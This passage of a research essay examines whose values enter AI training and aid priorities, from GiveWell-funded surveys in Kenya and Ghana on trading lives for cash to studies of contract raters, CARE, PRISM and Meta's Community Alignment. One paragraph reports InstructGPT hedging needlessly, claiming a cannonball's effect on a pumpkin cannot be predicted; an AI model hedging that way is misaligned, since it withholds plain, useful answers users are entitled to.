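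In the 2018 pilots, the ranking of ages also depended on the question. According to IDinsight's *High Level Results Summary*, most people would save small children before adults. But when interviewers asked which death would hurt a household most, respondents named people aged 20 to 40, because children might have to leave school if the breadwinner died. A researcher looking for a morality of family obligation might have found it only in answers to the second question. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) notes that studies in rich countries also found a preference for saving small children, while GiveWell's own staff had placed more weight on people over five.

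### Whom the comprehension checks removed

Before calculating what people would pay for safety, Redfern and colleagues removed the 37.1% of the sample who failed at least one of four checks. These people answered a simple question about chance wrongly even after an explanation, misjudged which of two people was more likely to die, preferred the weaker medicine at the same price, or offered more money for it. Such checks are reasonable because an answer about a 5-in-1,000 risk means little if the respondent has not understood the risk.

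The checks also changed the makeup of the sample. The average implied value was about $99,900 among everyone who answered, but $78,600 among those who passed. The checks removed 46% of Kenyans and 28% of Ghanaians, even though 68% of the Kenyans could read and write, compared with only 19% of the Ghanaians. Translation, or the way interviewers explained the questions, may account for some of that difference. A person who understood the question could also choose the weaker medicine because they distrust strong new ones. The estimate from those who passed represents people who reason about risk in the way the researchers expected, and their values may differ from those of the people who were removed.

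Passing the filter did not guarantee understanding either. According to GiveWell, only about 34% of respondents correctly identified at the first attempt whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the greater risk, and the filter did not include this question. The appendix to the 2024 paper gives 84% for the same question, but the paper's main text describes poor comprehension of scale, which fits the lower figure.

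The choice between lives and cash had an easier filter, which 88.4% passed. Respondents had to reject a programme that was worse in every way and give the same answer when a choice was repeated. These tests are of little use for judging never-switchers, because people with a firm principle would pass both, and so would people who heard "six children" and ignored the rest of the question.

### Confusion, wording or conviction

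Some decision-makers at GiveWell initially suspected that the answers reflected confusion in the survey process. If confusion had caused most of the refusals, they should have been more common in the country where more people failed the comprehension checks. But Ghanaians passed the checks more often than Kenyans and still refused about twice as often. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the countries differ in many other ways and the checks mostly tested understanding of probability, which the choice between lives and cash does not require.

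There is much stronger evidence that wording matters. In the 2018 pilots IDinsight tried a blunt version of the choice, in which one programme saved a child and the other only gave out cash. It also tried the version it later used in the main survey, in which both programmes saved children and gave cash. To see whether refusal was unusual, it put both versions to Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Redfern, Gould and colleagues (2019), in *Beneficiary Preferences Proposal for Scale-Up, 2019*, compared 268 Americans with 42 Kenyans:

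| Respondents | Both programmes save lives and give cash | One programme saves a life, the other gives cash |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who always chose lives | 30% | 18% |
| Kenyans who always chose lives | 19% | 79% |
| Americans who always chose cash | 10% | 21% |
| Kenyans who always chose cash | 12% | 2% |

On the version used in the main survey, Americans refused to give up a life for cash at least as often as Kenyans did. The Kenyan figure comes from about eight people, but the larger Kenyan sample in 2019 gave 23.8%, still below the American 30%. People in both countries gave similar reasons, most often that it is immoral to prefer cash to a life. So the existence of never-switchers is poor evidence of a distinctively non-Western morality. Ghana's 52.1% might reflect a cultural difference, but being non-Western cannot explain why Ghana differs from Kenya, and that gap is much larger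 than the one between Kenya and the United States.

The blunt question gave a very different result, with 79% of Kenyans refusing but only 18% of Americans. Culture could explain the gap, but so could the setting, since the Kenyans answered face to face and the Americans answered alone at a screen. It is harder to tell a visitor that you would let a child die so that other families can have money. IDinsight suspected this kind of social desirability bias (giving the answer that makes a good impression). Because both the country and the way of asking differed, the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Asking Kenyans in private, or Americans face to face at home, would have helped.

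IDinsight chose the version that produced fewer refusals. In *Responses to GiveWell Questions* (2019), IDinsight acknowledges that GiveWell's model needs people to trade lives against income, and that this creates a bias towards methods in which they do. It adds that researchers cannot average answers that include infinite values, even if some people truly hold them. The 37.8% who never switched in the main survey were responding to wording that had made refusal less common in the pilots.

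The refusals may have been sincere even though the wording affected them. When both programmes save children, a respondent may not notice that choosing more cash means one child fewer survives. The blunt version makes this obvious, and a person with a real principle against trading lives for money might apply it only then. The same document calls such refusals "a valid moral view" and contrasts them with answers to another pilot question, in which over 80% of people would not accept any extra risk to themselves for a higher income. IDinsight thought those answers unrealistic, because people in the area work at the docks and ride motorcycle taxis into town to earn money. A person can, without contradiction, risk their own life for wages and believe they have no right to trade the life of someone else's child for cash.

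Some never-switchers doubted that the cash would help. In the last pilot, 21% of respondents had doubts about how families would use it, and some expected them to spend it on alcohol or fancy furniture. A person who expects most of the money to go on alcohol may trade off lives against useful help at an ordinary rate, but not believe that the transfers would be useful. Redfern and colleagues found the same scepticism among some never-switchers in the main survey, though they do not say how many.

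Cash can also save children. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, studied a large experiment in rural Kenya and found that transfers around the time of a birth increased hospital deliveries by 45% and allowed mothers to work less. According to WBHM's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies’ lives*, infants whose families received $1,000 were nearly half as likely to die as those whose families received nothing. The effect faded quickly when the money came more than three months before or after the birth, but 10,000 transfers to poor households would still probably save more than one child. A person who knew this and cared only about the number of children saved should have chosen the cash. Those who still refused it either accepted the interviewer's description, in which one child fewer survived, or gave special importance to saving a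 child directly.

### The 2025 pilots

GiveWell paid IDinsight to try again in 2025. The team ran small pilots in Homa Bay, Kenya, then larger ones in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, in northern India. It borrowed several techniques for getting more realistic answers. Respondents explained the question back to the interviewer, said how certain they were, and had time to think. Interviewers warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. Some versions of the survey offered rewards, for instance for guessing what other people would choose.

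These techniques did not make the answers more consistent than those of 2019. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents in Kenya said no number of extra cash transfers would persuade them to save one child fewer. Carelessness and simple misunderstanding are therefore less likely explanations than they were in 2019. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that many respondents gave "deontological moral commitments" as their reason for putting life first. These are duties that hold whatever the benefits of breaking them, such as a duty not to let a child die for the sake of money.

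The pilots also asked about other kinds of help, and the results complicate this explanation. A large share of respondents would not give up treatment of children's anaemia for any number of cash transfers. Nearly everyone refused to choose cash if it left a young woman who was not yet pregnant without access to family planning, a refusal that the sanctity of life can hardly explain. People may believe that a community owes its members health care, or they may dislike any option that openly takes something away from a named person. If they dislike such options, the wording of the choice may also account for some of the refusals to trade lives.

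IDinsight concluded that asking what people would pay remains the best way to value lives against income. Such questions produce more usable numbers, but partly because they don't allow the never-switchers' answer. Nobody can offer more money than she has, so even a person who considers life priceless must name a finite amount. In a 2018 pilot about a fatal disease, people explained their answers with remarks such as "Life is more valuable than anything", and many named the largest sum they could imagine paying. The researcher records such sums as prices, although the people naming them are still refusing to trade life against money.

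Many never-switchers seem to have been expressing a sincere principle, given the reasons they offered and how little the improved methods changed the results, but the surveys cannot show how many. IDinsight suggests letting people discuss such choices in groups, so they could state a principle instead of revealing it through repeated refusals. However, respondents who want to impress an interviewer may want to impress their neighbours even more.

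### How GiveWell used the answers

IDinsight converted the results into moral weights by dividing the dollar value of a life by $286, the estimated yearly consumption of a person receiving cash transfers. GiveWell had not yet checked this step when it published the figures. Preventing the death of a child under five was equivalent to doubling consumption for a year for 143 people, based on what respondents would pay, or for 318 people, based on the community choices. In November 2019 GiveWell provisionally raised its own weight for children under five from 48 to 100, and its weight for people aged five and over from 85 to 100. It credited the survey and independent arguments for giving health more weight, and said the change had little effect on how it divided money among charities that year.

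A year later, GiveWell was more doubtful, writing in an internal document that it later published, "we don't really trust the results as providing a coherent and accurate picture" (GiveWell, 2020). It thought the questions were too hard and worried that people had tried to appear virtuous. It accepted that a value above $10 million per life "might be a true preference", but did not find it helpful for allocating money. To decide how much weight to give deaths at different ages, it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors and gave their answers 60% of the weight. A standard measure of years of life lost, which also stood in for the survey of Ghanaians and Kenyans, received 30%. GiveWell chose this approach for practical reasons. The donors had answered detailed questions about newborns and stillbirths, which the African survey had not covered, and the African results for single years of age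 were erratic. GiveWell kept the balance between lives and income close to the level it had adopted after the African survey.

The never-switchers' answer is more useful than GiveWell allowed. Taken literally, it means a funder should spend everything on saving children until no more can be saved, and only then give out cash. GiveWell objects that this would require governments in poor countries to behave very differently, and that people there often pay little for preventive medicine. The second point is weaker than it looks, because people may not know how well a medicine works. A better objection is that the rule would override the 62% of respondents who either accepted some exchange or always preferred the cash. In Ghana, though, any finite exchange rate would override the majority.

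In early 2025, GiveWell still valued preventing a young child's death about 116 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, it estimated a 70% chance that it would fund another full survey after the pilots, and a 15% chance that such a survey would change that ratio by more than half.

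## Contract raters who apply a company's rules

The villagers in Ghana and Kenya spoke for themselves and their communities, even when the questions suited them badly. A hired rater in Manila, by contrast, keeps her work only while her employer approves of her judgments, so she may have good reason to leave even strong views about what relatives owe one another out of her ratings. That could be one way a largely non-WEIRD workforce produces the WEIRD judgments that Smart and colleagues describe.

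### What OpenAI asked of its raters

InstructGPT dates from 2022 but remains a useful case because OpenAI described the work in some detail. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) point out in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that OpenAI reported who its raters were, while most later makers of human-written preference data have not.

OpenAI found its about forty contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. According to Ouyang and colleagues, it wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. So it screened applicants on their agreement with the researchers and on how well they identified and responded to sensitive prompts. This was a sensible way to exclude careless people, but because the researchers' own answers were the standard,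 an applicant could also score lower for having a different idea of what is insulting.

When the contractors evaluated finished models, they scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and then worked through a list of yes-or-no questions. Some questions were close to factual, such as whether the answer made things up or ignored a length limit. Others required raters to apply a norm. To decide whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, they had to imagine a business's standards. They also had to decide whether it denigrated a "protected class", a term from American anti-discrimination law, and whether it expressed a moral judgment. A reply telling the user that he owes his cousin the school fees would presumably count as a moral judgment. But a rater who is used to hearing that adults are responsible for their own finances might not notice that a reply saying so also takes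 a moral position.

Early in the project, raters also said whether an answer was "potentially harmful". OpenAI replaced that question with narrower ones because raters had to guess too much about how people would use the answer. The change probably made the ratings more consistent, and it also left raters less room to apply their own idea of harm.

At least one instruction seems to have shaped the model directly. OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT became prone to hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame, which would mean the model learned some of this habit from OpenAI's rules rather than from the raters' own beliefs. They did not test this by training a second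 model without the instruction.

Many of the prompts gave raters little chance to express moral views anyway. Nearly 46% were requests to generate text, such as a story about a bear who goes to the beach, and two people with opposite ideas about family duty can easily agree on which story is better. Another 14% were requests to summarise, rewrite or classify text.

### Why a rater might guess what the client wants

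A company can hire raters in a country and still miss most opinions there because of which applicants it selects. Suppose 100 people in Manila apply for rating work, and 30 of them judge family obligations much as the company's researchers do. If the screening test favours those 30, the data will contain almost nothing from the other 70, even if everyone hired answers sincerely.

Raters may also learn to give the answers a company wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies and researchers commonly select raters by their past accuracy, their speed and how rarely they disagree with other raters. Suppose a company hides test items with predetermined answers among the ordinary work and drops any rater who matches fewer than 85% of them. One rater disagrees with the company only about family obligations, which come up in a fifth of the test items. If she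 answers honestly, she will match 80% and lose the job. But if she works out that the company prefers politely refusing a cousin's request, she can give that answer and keep the job. The company would then never learn that she still disagrees.

The InstructGPT figures give only weak support to this account. OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of unscreened raters agreed 77.3% of the time. If screening had made the raters unusually alike, the screened group should have agreed more often. The comparison is not decisive, because both groups worked on the same project and raters can agree with one another without agreeing with the researchers. But it suggests that a shared task can produce as much agreement as a selective test.

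OpenAI's raters also had some freedom. Most comparisons had only one rater, so there was no second answer to contradict the first. Ouyang and colleagues describe working closely with the contractors and do not mention withholding pay from people who disagreed. However, they list being paid as one influence on the raters' preferences, along with the instructions and the people who gave them.

### What the field studies found

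The claim about pay comes from research on other employers. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on data annotation (labelling or rating material for AI) published at seven academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. They use the term "performative alignment" for a pattern they see in poorer countries, where the threat of non-payment forces workers to suppress their own cultural truths and guess what the client wants. They make this claim in one sentence, citing three studies from 2022. Two of the review's eight authors each co-wrote one of those studies.

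Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied work that foreign clients sent to Venezuela and Argentina. They analysed task instructions, interviewed workers, managers and clients, and observed online platforms and an outsourcing company. They found that clients used instructions to impose their own interpretations of data, and that poverty and dependence left workers no option but to obey. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), which draws on this research, adds that national institutions do too little to protect these workers, so foreign platforms can set and enforce rules to their own advantage.

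For India, the review relies on *Whose AI Dream?*, in which Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 people who build AI systems. They concluded that the interests, priorities and values of people higher up dictate the annotators' work. The remaining study, by Varanasi and colleagues, concerns low-income women who do online piecework. Munir and colleagues cite it for the observation that some women in South Asia annotate in secret, on cheap devices, because of what their families expect of them. These women have little time to argue with a client about a label.

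*Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes how work was checked at two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities. The company's head office won contracts and passed them on to the centres, where each project had a team of entry-level annotators and senior annotators who checked their work. Some projects involved hundreds of annotators and more than 50,000 annotations a day. An annotator who thought a category made no sense in her town would therefore have to persuade a checker, who would have to persuade head office, which would have to persuade the client, so it would be much quicker to use the category anyway.

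These studies are good evidence that annotators obey instructions, but weaker evidence for the more specific claim that they suppress cultural truths. The organisation in Argentina had people annotate images and other digital content, and much work of that kind conflicts with nobody's values. For example, someone who draws boxes around pedestrians for a self-driving car is following a foreign client's rules, but probably has no conflicting values to hide. Interviews can explain why workers comply, but not how many ratings would have been different if the workers had felt free. The fieldwork was also done in Latin America and South Asia, so its findings may not apply to raters in Nairobi or Lagos, though the same pressures seem likely there.

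A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a company's rules and checks remove cultural differences from ratings. Researchers could have the same people in several countries rate the same answers twice. The first time, raters would follow the company's rules, and their pay would depend on hidden checks. The second time, they would rate in private with guaranteed pay, using the standards they would use to advise their own relatives. If countries differed much more in the private ratings, the rules and checks would be removing cultural differences. The raters would have had little to suppress if the two sets of ratings looked the same.

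Some research suggests that raters' backgrounds affect the data. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. In other work, people from a region often called exaggerated depictions of it harmful, while outsiders called the same depictions representative. A third team found that changing who sat on a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Raters' backgrounds therefore still have some effect despite the pressure to conform. But the other 86% of the jury's decisions stayed the same, even though one would expect people's identities to matter a good deal in judging toxicity.

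### Opinions before and after training

Even if raters put their values into their ratings, those values still have to get from the ratings into the model. Ryan and colleagues looked at the end of this process by comparing four small chatbots with the base models they were built on, Llama 2 and Mistral, which had learned only to continue text.

They took 245 questions from international surveys that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each question, they compared the model's probability of picking each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 when two sets of shares are identical to 1 when they do not overlap at all. They then subtracted it from 1 to get an agreement score. If a model says yes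 with 60% probability, while 50% of Americans and 30% of Jordanians say yes, its agreement is about 0.99 with the Americans and about 0.93 with the Jordanians.

The table gives that gap, in percentage points, before and after Meta turned Llama 2 into Llama 2 Chat. A positive number means the model was closer to Americans than to people in the other country.

| Compared with the United States | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
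|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chatbots showed similar trends. Each base model had been closer to Nigerians than to Americans, and each chatbot was closer to Americans. Relative agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly. The shifts were a few points in small models that are now old, but they all went in the same direction.

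The study gives little evidence that American raters caused the shift towards American opinion. Of the four chatbots, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. The makers of the other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, used judgments from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and their chatbots shifted the same way. The study also cannot separate the effect of the ratings on Llama 2 Chat from the effect of the example answers it first learned to imitate, because Meta did not release the version in between. Ryan and colleagues worked with finished models and did not change one part of the training at a time, so they could not establish the cause.

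Their other results suggest that the example answers may matter more than the ratings. In one test, a model had to name a secret word after reading a conversation in which one player gave hints and another tried to guess it. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian English. Training one Mistral-based model on example answers raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. The later training on preferences made much less difference. Zephyr learned from the same example conversations, 99.9% of which were in English.

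Ryan and colleagues also tested Starling's reward model for preferences among countries. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States second, behind Morocco. For about twenty countries that Gallup had asked Americans about, its ranking closely matched American opinion, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. The comparison included no other nation's ranking, so the match may partly reflect preferences that people elsewhere share, such as preferring Canada to North Korea. The reward model was trained on feedback from GPT-4, so its apparently American preferences did not come directly from American raters.

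The Starling chatbot, which was trained against that reward model, did not adopt its ranking of countries and instead ranked them much as its base model, Mistral, did. Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model has little influence on subjects that do not come up during training. The same would apply to human raters. A thousand Nigerian raters could agree about what a man owes his cousin, but the chatbot might learn nothing from them if its training prompts did not cover family obligations.

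### Native speakers asked about their own cultures

For *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a project at Georgia Institute of Technology and Sony, native speakers instead scored answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted what people in their culture would expect. The dataset has 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and about 31,700 rated answers. Some questions came from existing collections. To find more about everyday life, students living abroad searched social media for posts about culture shock, on the theory that people notice their own culture's unspoken rules when they go somewhere that doesn't share them.

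Guo and colleagues used the best and worst answers to each question to train several small chatbots, then compared the results with training on general preference data. One alternative was UltraFeedback, a set of judgments by GPT-4 that others had translated into Chinese and Arabic. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, marked the chatbots' answers out of 10 by comparing them with answers that people had approved:

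| Chatbot and test | Before | After UltraFeedback | After CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Chinese | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabic | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Arabic | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 |

CARE usually produced better results than the general data, but often not by much. Guo and colleagues stress that it did so with 3 to 17 times fewer examples. That is true for the Arabic sets and the largest Japanese one, but not for Chinese, where CARE had 1,513 training questions and the two translated collections had about 1,700 and 2,000 pairs of answers. A fairer comparison is with HelpSteer3, which also contains human judgments but covers general topics. Its Chinese portion, with about 1,100 pairs, is somewhat smaller than CARE's. CARE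 produced better Chinese results for three of four chatbots and slightly worse ones for the fourth.

The results show that native speakers' ratings can improve a model's handling of their culture, but not that hiring native speakers is enough. CARE also differed from the general collections in its questions, which were about local life, and its instructions, which told raters to judge by local expectations. A Japanese contractor following OpenAI's 2022 rules had neither such questions nor such instructions. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues varied only the questions and kept the number of training examples the same. A chatbot trained only on questions about foreign cultures scored 4.69 on Chinese culture and 2.98 on Arab culture. When the training included examples about the local culture, the scores were 4.87 and 3.50. The subject of the questions therefore made some difference even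 when native speakers did the rating.

Most of what CARE measures is closer to knowledge than to values. Its categories include local foods and places, proverbs, etiquette and things that everyone in a culture takes for granted, as well as opinions. Extra raters who scored a sample of the same answers agreed closely with the original raters, much more so than one would expect if the questions were about divisive moral issues. A chatbot can learn what a Chinese host expects of a guest without learning how a Chinese family should settle a quarrel over an inheritance.

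Only two Chinese speakers, two Arabic speakers and five Japanese speakers did the main rating, and two Arabic speakers cannot represent the range of opinion from Morocco to Oman. Being native speakers also did not make the raters experts on every subject. Native speakers said they knew the answer at once to 96% of the Chinese questions about social norms, but to only 17% of the Japanese questions about particular foods, places and other cultural items, and to 20% of the Arabic questions about language and proverbs. For subjects like these last two, choosing raters by nationality is a poor substitute for choosing people who know the subject.

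### When a model applies the rules

AI models now supply many of the judgments in training data, and they can apply written criteria in place of a human rater. By 2023, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr were already being trained on judgments that GPT-4 made this way. An AI rater doesn't need the threat of non-payment to follow the rules, and it has no family ties of its own to influence its ratings. But where the criteria are vague, it has to rely on what it learned in its own training.

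Munir and colleagues describe an arrangement in between, in which a model proposes a judgment and a person checks it. People are more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. Suppose a rater in Dhaka sees the two answers about school fees with the polite refusal already marked as better. She might have chosen the other answer on a blank form, but now she has to decide that the model is wrong and perhaps explain why. People can also check only a small sample of the millions of machine-made items.

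Munir and colleagues cite research in which automatic judges tended to favour the perspective of managers and decision-makers over that of people harmed by a decision. The judges also underestimated insults to disabled people that disabled people themselves noticed. But a model can do well when it has a good human answer to compare with. In the CARE study, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. It was given an approved answer each time, so this doesn't prove that it could have recognised good Arab manners without one.

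As models take over more of the rating, the written criteria matter more, because fewer human raters are left to interpret or quietly ignore them. One advantage is that outsiders can read and criticise published rules, which they can't do with the private guesses of forty contractors. Miceli and Posada recommend making the worldviews in task instructions explicit, and that is easier when the instructions are public.

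Developers could also let other people help write the rules. Munir and colleagues argue that the people a system affects should help define harm, safety and cultural relevance before labelling starts. One project they cite, Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2024, used public input to align a language model. Such consultation can still leave cultural bias in place, as Galtung's dialogues about human needs did, because somebody has to choose whom to consult and in which languages, and then condense the comments into a few principles.

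As with the word "helpful", people can agree on a principle and mean different things by it. People in Manila, Lagos and Ohio might all approve a principle telling the model to respect the user's family. The model would still have to choose between advising a user to pay a cousin's school fees and advising them to decline kindly, and the people who approved the principle may never have discussed which of these respects the family.

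## Which answers people are offered: PRISM and Community Alignment

In most projects, a language model writes the answers that raters choose between. If both answers about the cousin's school fees tell the user to protect his savings first, a rater in Lagos and a rater in Ohio may choose the same one even if they disagree about what he owes his cousin. A company could therefore recruit raters from every country, let them judge freely, and still learn little about their values.

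Two large projects make it possible to check how much this matters. A team led from the University of Oxford recruited an unusually wide range of raters to build a dataset called PRISM. In a later project called Community Alignment, researchers at Meta found that the answers in PRISM were too similar for training to recover some common preferences.

### Who took part in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to record who each rater was, which many earlier datasets had left out. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes of work. They received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so they had no company rules to apply.

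Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued talking to the model they rated highest. Afterwards they rated possible reasons for their choice. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to the participant's profile. Kirk and colleagues won a best paper award for it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

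PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. The researchers wanted samples of at least 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, so these two countries made up at least two-fifths of the total. The team ran separate studies in 33 other countries, with quotas to give each region a similar number of people. These regions included continental Europe, Canada and Australia, and 94% of the Middle Eastern group came from Israel. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that White Western participants still dominated the sample, so people from outside the West were a minority. All participants needed fluent English, a computer and a Prolific account, and about 99% of the text is in English.

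The ratings suggest that the choice of raters matters. In simulations where 100 American men picked one chatbot for everybody, their choice tended to suit Americans in general less well than one made by 100 people from the representative sample. Even the most popular model came first only about 45% of the time when Americans compared it with up to three others. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. These regional differences are uncertain, because rankings based on any 100 people varied a good deal by chance.

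Kirk and colleagues also mention that companies had already tuned the models to particular norms before anyone in the study rated them. Better recruitment cannot solve this problem, because a group's ratings cannot reveal a preference for a kind of answer that no model gave.

### A message about a loss

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would welcome an answer expressing the hope that their faith will give them strength. Others would prefer a secular answer, such as a reminder that healing takes time. A developer who wants to serve both groups can learn who prefers which only if raters see an answer of each kind.

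Suppose 1,000 raters compare two secular answers, one warm and one brisk, and 600 of them would have preferred a religious one. Almost everyone picks the warm answer. A reward model trained on these choices correctly learns to score warm answers higher, but it learns nothing about the preference for religious answers, because 1,000 atheists would have made the same choices. When the model later scores a religious answer, the score depends on what it learned from other data. Hiring another 10,000 religious raters would not change this if they compared the same two answers.

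The two kinds of comfort may not be enough either. The message does not mention whether the user has lost a husband or a job. A widow in Varanasi might want comfort less than she wants to know how to tell her husband's relatives, or what they will expect her son to do at the funeral. The model could ask her. In an article by the Oxford Internet Institute, Kirk gives a similar example. She thinks a model that helps people plan weddings should ask which kind of wedding the user has in mind, since weddings vary. PRISM participants gave slightly higher ratings to answers that ended with a question, but raters can reward a good question only if one of the answers they are offered includes it.

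### What 15,000 people chose

Meta's researchers first published their study in 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 about everyday matters, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a question about which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each prompt came with four answers of two or three sentences, and the participant picked one.

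One of the four answers was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. Of the other three, two expressed opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced between them. Llama also drafted these three when instructed to vary the values, and the researchers then selected and labelled them. Professional translators produced French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions. Half of the Indian participants read Hindi and half read English.

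For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel described in 2005. They had analysed the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of many countries, using factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds questions whose answers tend to go together. The questions covered matters such as the importance of God, national pride and whether abortion is ever justifiable. If people who consider God very important also tend to be proud of their nation, a single number can summarise much of both answers.

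The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put less weight on these and more on reason and individual choice. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first, and Inglehart and Welzel associate them with suspicion of outsiders and low trust. Self-expression values stress personal autonomy, protection of the environment, tolerance of foreigners and gay people, and a say in public decisions.

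Zhang and colleagues gave a traditional answer 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1, then averaged the scores of the answers each person picked. They scored survival and self-expression in the same way. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle, but many people were distinctly traditional or secular-rational, and many leaned clearly towards survival or self-expression. Scores differed little between countries, whereas Inglehart and Welzel had found large differences on the same dimensions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their survey didn't find such differences because its prompts were about everyday matters.

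### How to read the 41% figure

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, a newer group than PRISM's, and let each answer in its own way. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer from the survey, and the researchers averaged these judgments into a score for each model. In English, nearly all the scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two scales. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers matched only 41% of human preference scores.

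The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both the secular-rational and self-expression dimensions. If the lowest model scores were 0.55 for secular-rational and 0.6 for self-expression, a person with 0.7 and 0.8 would count as matched, but a person with 0.3 and 0.8 would not. This rule is generous to the models, since someone who always picked the most secular answer could count as matched even if no model went that far. The figure does not mean that people would like 41% of the answers.

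The main analysis also left out every case in which a participant picked Llama's default answer. Participants did so often:

| Country | Picked the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random choice among four options would give 25%, so the default was popular everywhere. The researchers excluded it because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants had two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. The correction is reasonable, but it removes much of the evidence that people were content with what the model wrote. When the researchers put these choices back in, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though many still scored on the survival side. The scores remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

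The best sign of a cultural difference in the survey is that Americans picked the default most often and Indians least often. Translation is unlikely to fully explain this, because half of the Indian participants read the answers in English. But the percentages don't show whether Indians disliked the default's values, its tone or the products it recommended.

Excluding the default also leaves little information about each person. Of the 20 prompts a participant saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven for each if the prompts were evenly divided. An American who picked the default 61% of the time would have fewer than three answers left on each. Someone with three answers per dimension who ignored values and picked at random among the labelled options would have a 63% chance of scoring at least 0.5 on a given dimension, and about a 40% chance of doing so on both. If the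 lowest model scores were near 0.5, people choosing this way would match the models about as often as the real participants did.

So many participants preferred the default that they were surely not choosing at random. But careless choices, or choices that ignored the values, would also produce the wide spread of scores around the middle, which was much the same in every country. Zhang and colleagues accept that participants may have judged the answers by considerations other than the labelled values. Comparing each person's score on half of the prompts with their score on the other half would help show whether the differences between people are stable.

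An earlier exploratory study gives some independent support. About 200 people in each country answered questions on Remesh, an online platform for group discussion and voting. They could describe a better answer when they disliked all the options, and they wrote their own preferred answers to four prompts. When the researchers sorted what people had written, the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions stood out. The samples were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers had chosen those dimensions in advance as likely candidates, but the participants were not limited to answers that Llama had drafted.

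### Why four ordinary samples look alike

The finding about what models write does not depend on the survey. Developers usually get several candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. The answers differ because the model chooses words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way at a temperature of one, which is fairly high. Averaged across the models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one.

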